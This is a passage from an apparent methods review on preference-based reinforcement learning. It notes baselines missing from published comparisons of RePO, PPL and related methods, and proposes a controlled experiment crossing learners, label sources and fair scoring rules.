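*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses DPPO and OPPO as baselines for a new offline method, along with several methods that learn from the true reward, but it leaves out CPL and PPL. For language models, Kim and colleagues compare RePO with DPO, KTO and three other variants, but not with CPL or PPL. Leaving out CPL matters little because, on complete answers to the same prompt, its version with a reference policy has the same loss as DPO. Leaving out PPL matters more, since a comparison could show whether RePO's reference policy helps. The RePO and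 PPL papers share two authors, and most of the published evidence for either method comes from the people who designed it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would train every learner on labels from every source. The learners would be P-IQL, IPL, CPL, DPPO, OPPO, imitation, and PPL, which would be run once with true policy labels and once with pseudo-labels. The labels would come from partial return, optimal-advantage regret, behaviour-policy regret and people. All four sources would label the same pairs of segments, so that no learner had more or better comparisons than another.

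The data should also vary, coming from either one policy of middling skill, one weak policy, or a mixture of weak and skilled policies. With six tasks and four training runs per condition, the experiment would need about 2,300 runs before tuning. Each learner should get the same number of tuning attempts on separate tasks. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem in the CPL re-run, where the settings may have suited one method but not another.

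If assumptions about judges matter in practice, each learner should do best on the labels that match its assumption, as in the L/R table. If one learner did best on all the synthetic labels, the likely reason would be its algorithm rather than its assumption about judges. If PPL with true policy labels beat the pseudo-label version only on behaviour-policy regret, that would be good evidence that the policy labels do what Cho and colleagues intend.

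The experimenters should also choose the scoring rule in advance. Hejna and colleagues used the peak of the average training curve rather than the score after a fixed amount of training or the average of each run's best score, the last of which they found too optimistic. But chance inflates any peak, especially for methods with unstable training. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 60% throughout training, with four runs and 200 test episodes per score, chance alone would make the peak of the average curve about 3 points too high and the average of the separate peaks about 6 points too high.

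Evaluating a fixed final checkpoint avoids this. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does so for its own method and averages the results over five seeds. To avoid penalizing methods that overfit early, the experimenters could choose each method's training length on the tuning tasks and then keep it fixed.

Experimenters can use the human labels to answer part of the question before training a policy. Most randomly chosen pairs are uninformative because the measures rank them the same way, so the experimenters should select pairs that the measures rank differently and count how often people's choices match each measure. Labelling 1,000 pairs for each of the 18 datasets would take about 50 hours at ten seconds per answer.

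Half of the judges should watch the policy behind each segment play several complete episodes before comparing the segments. If they judge by behaviour-policy regret, this would change their answers when a clip ends before a weak policy's usual mistake, but it would not if they judge by optimal advantage.
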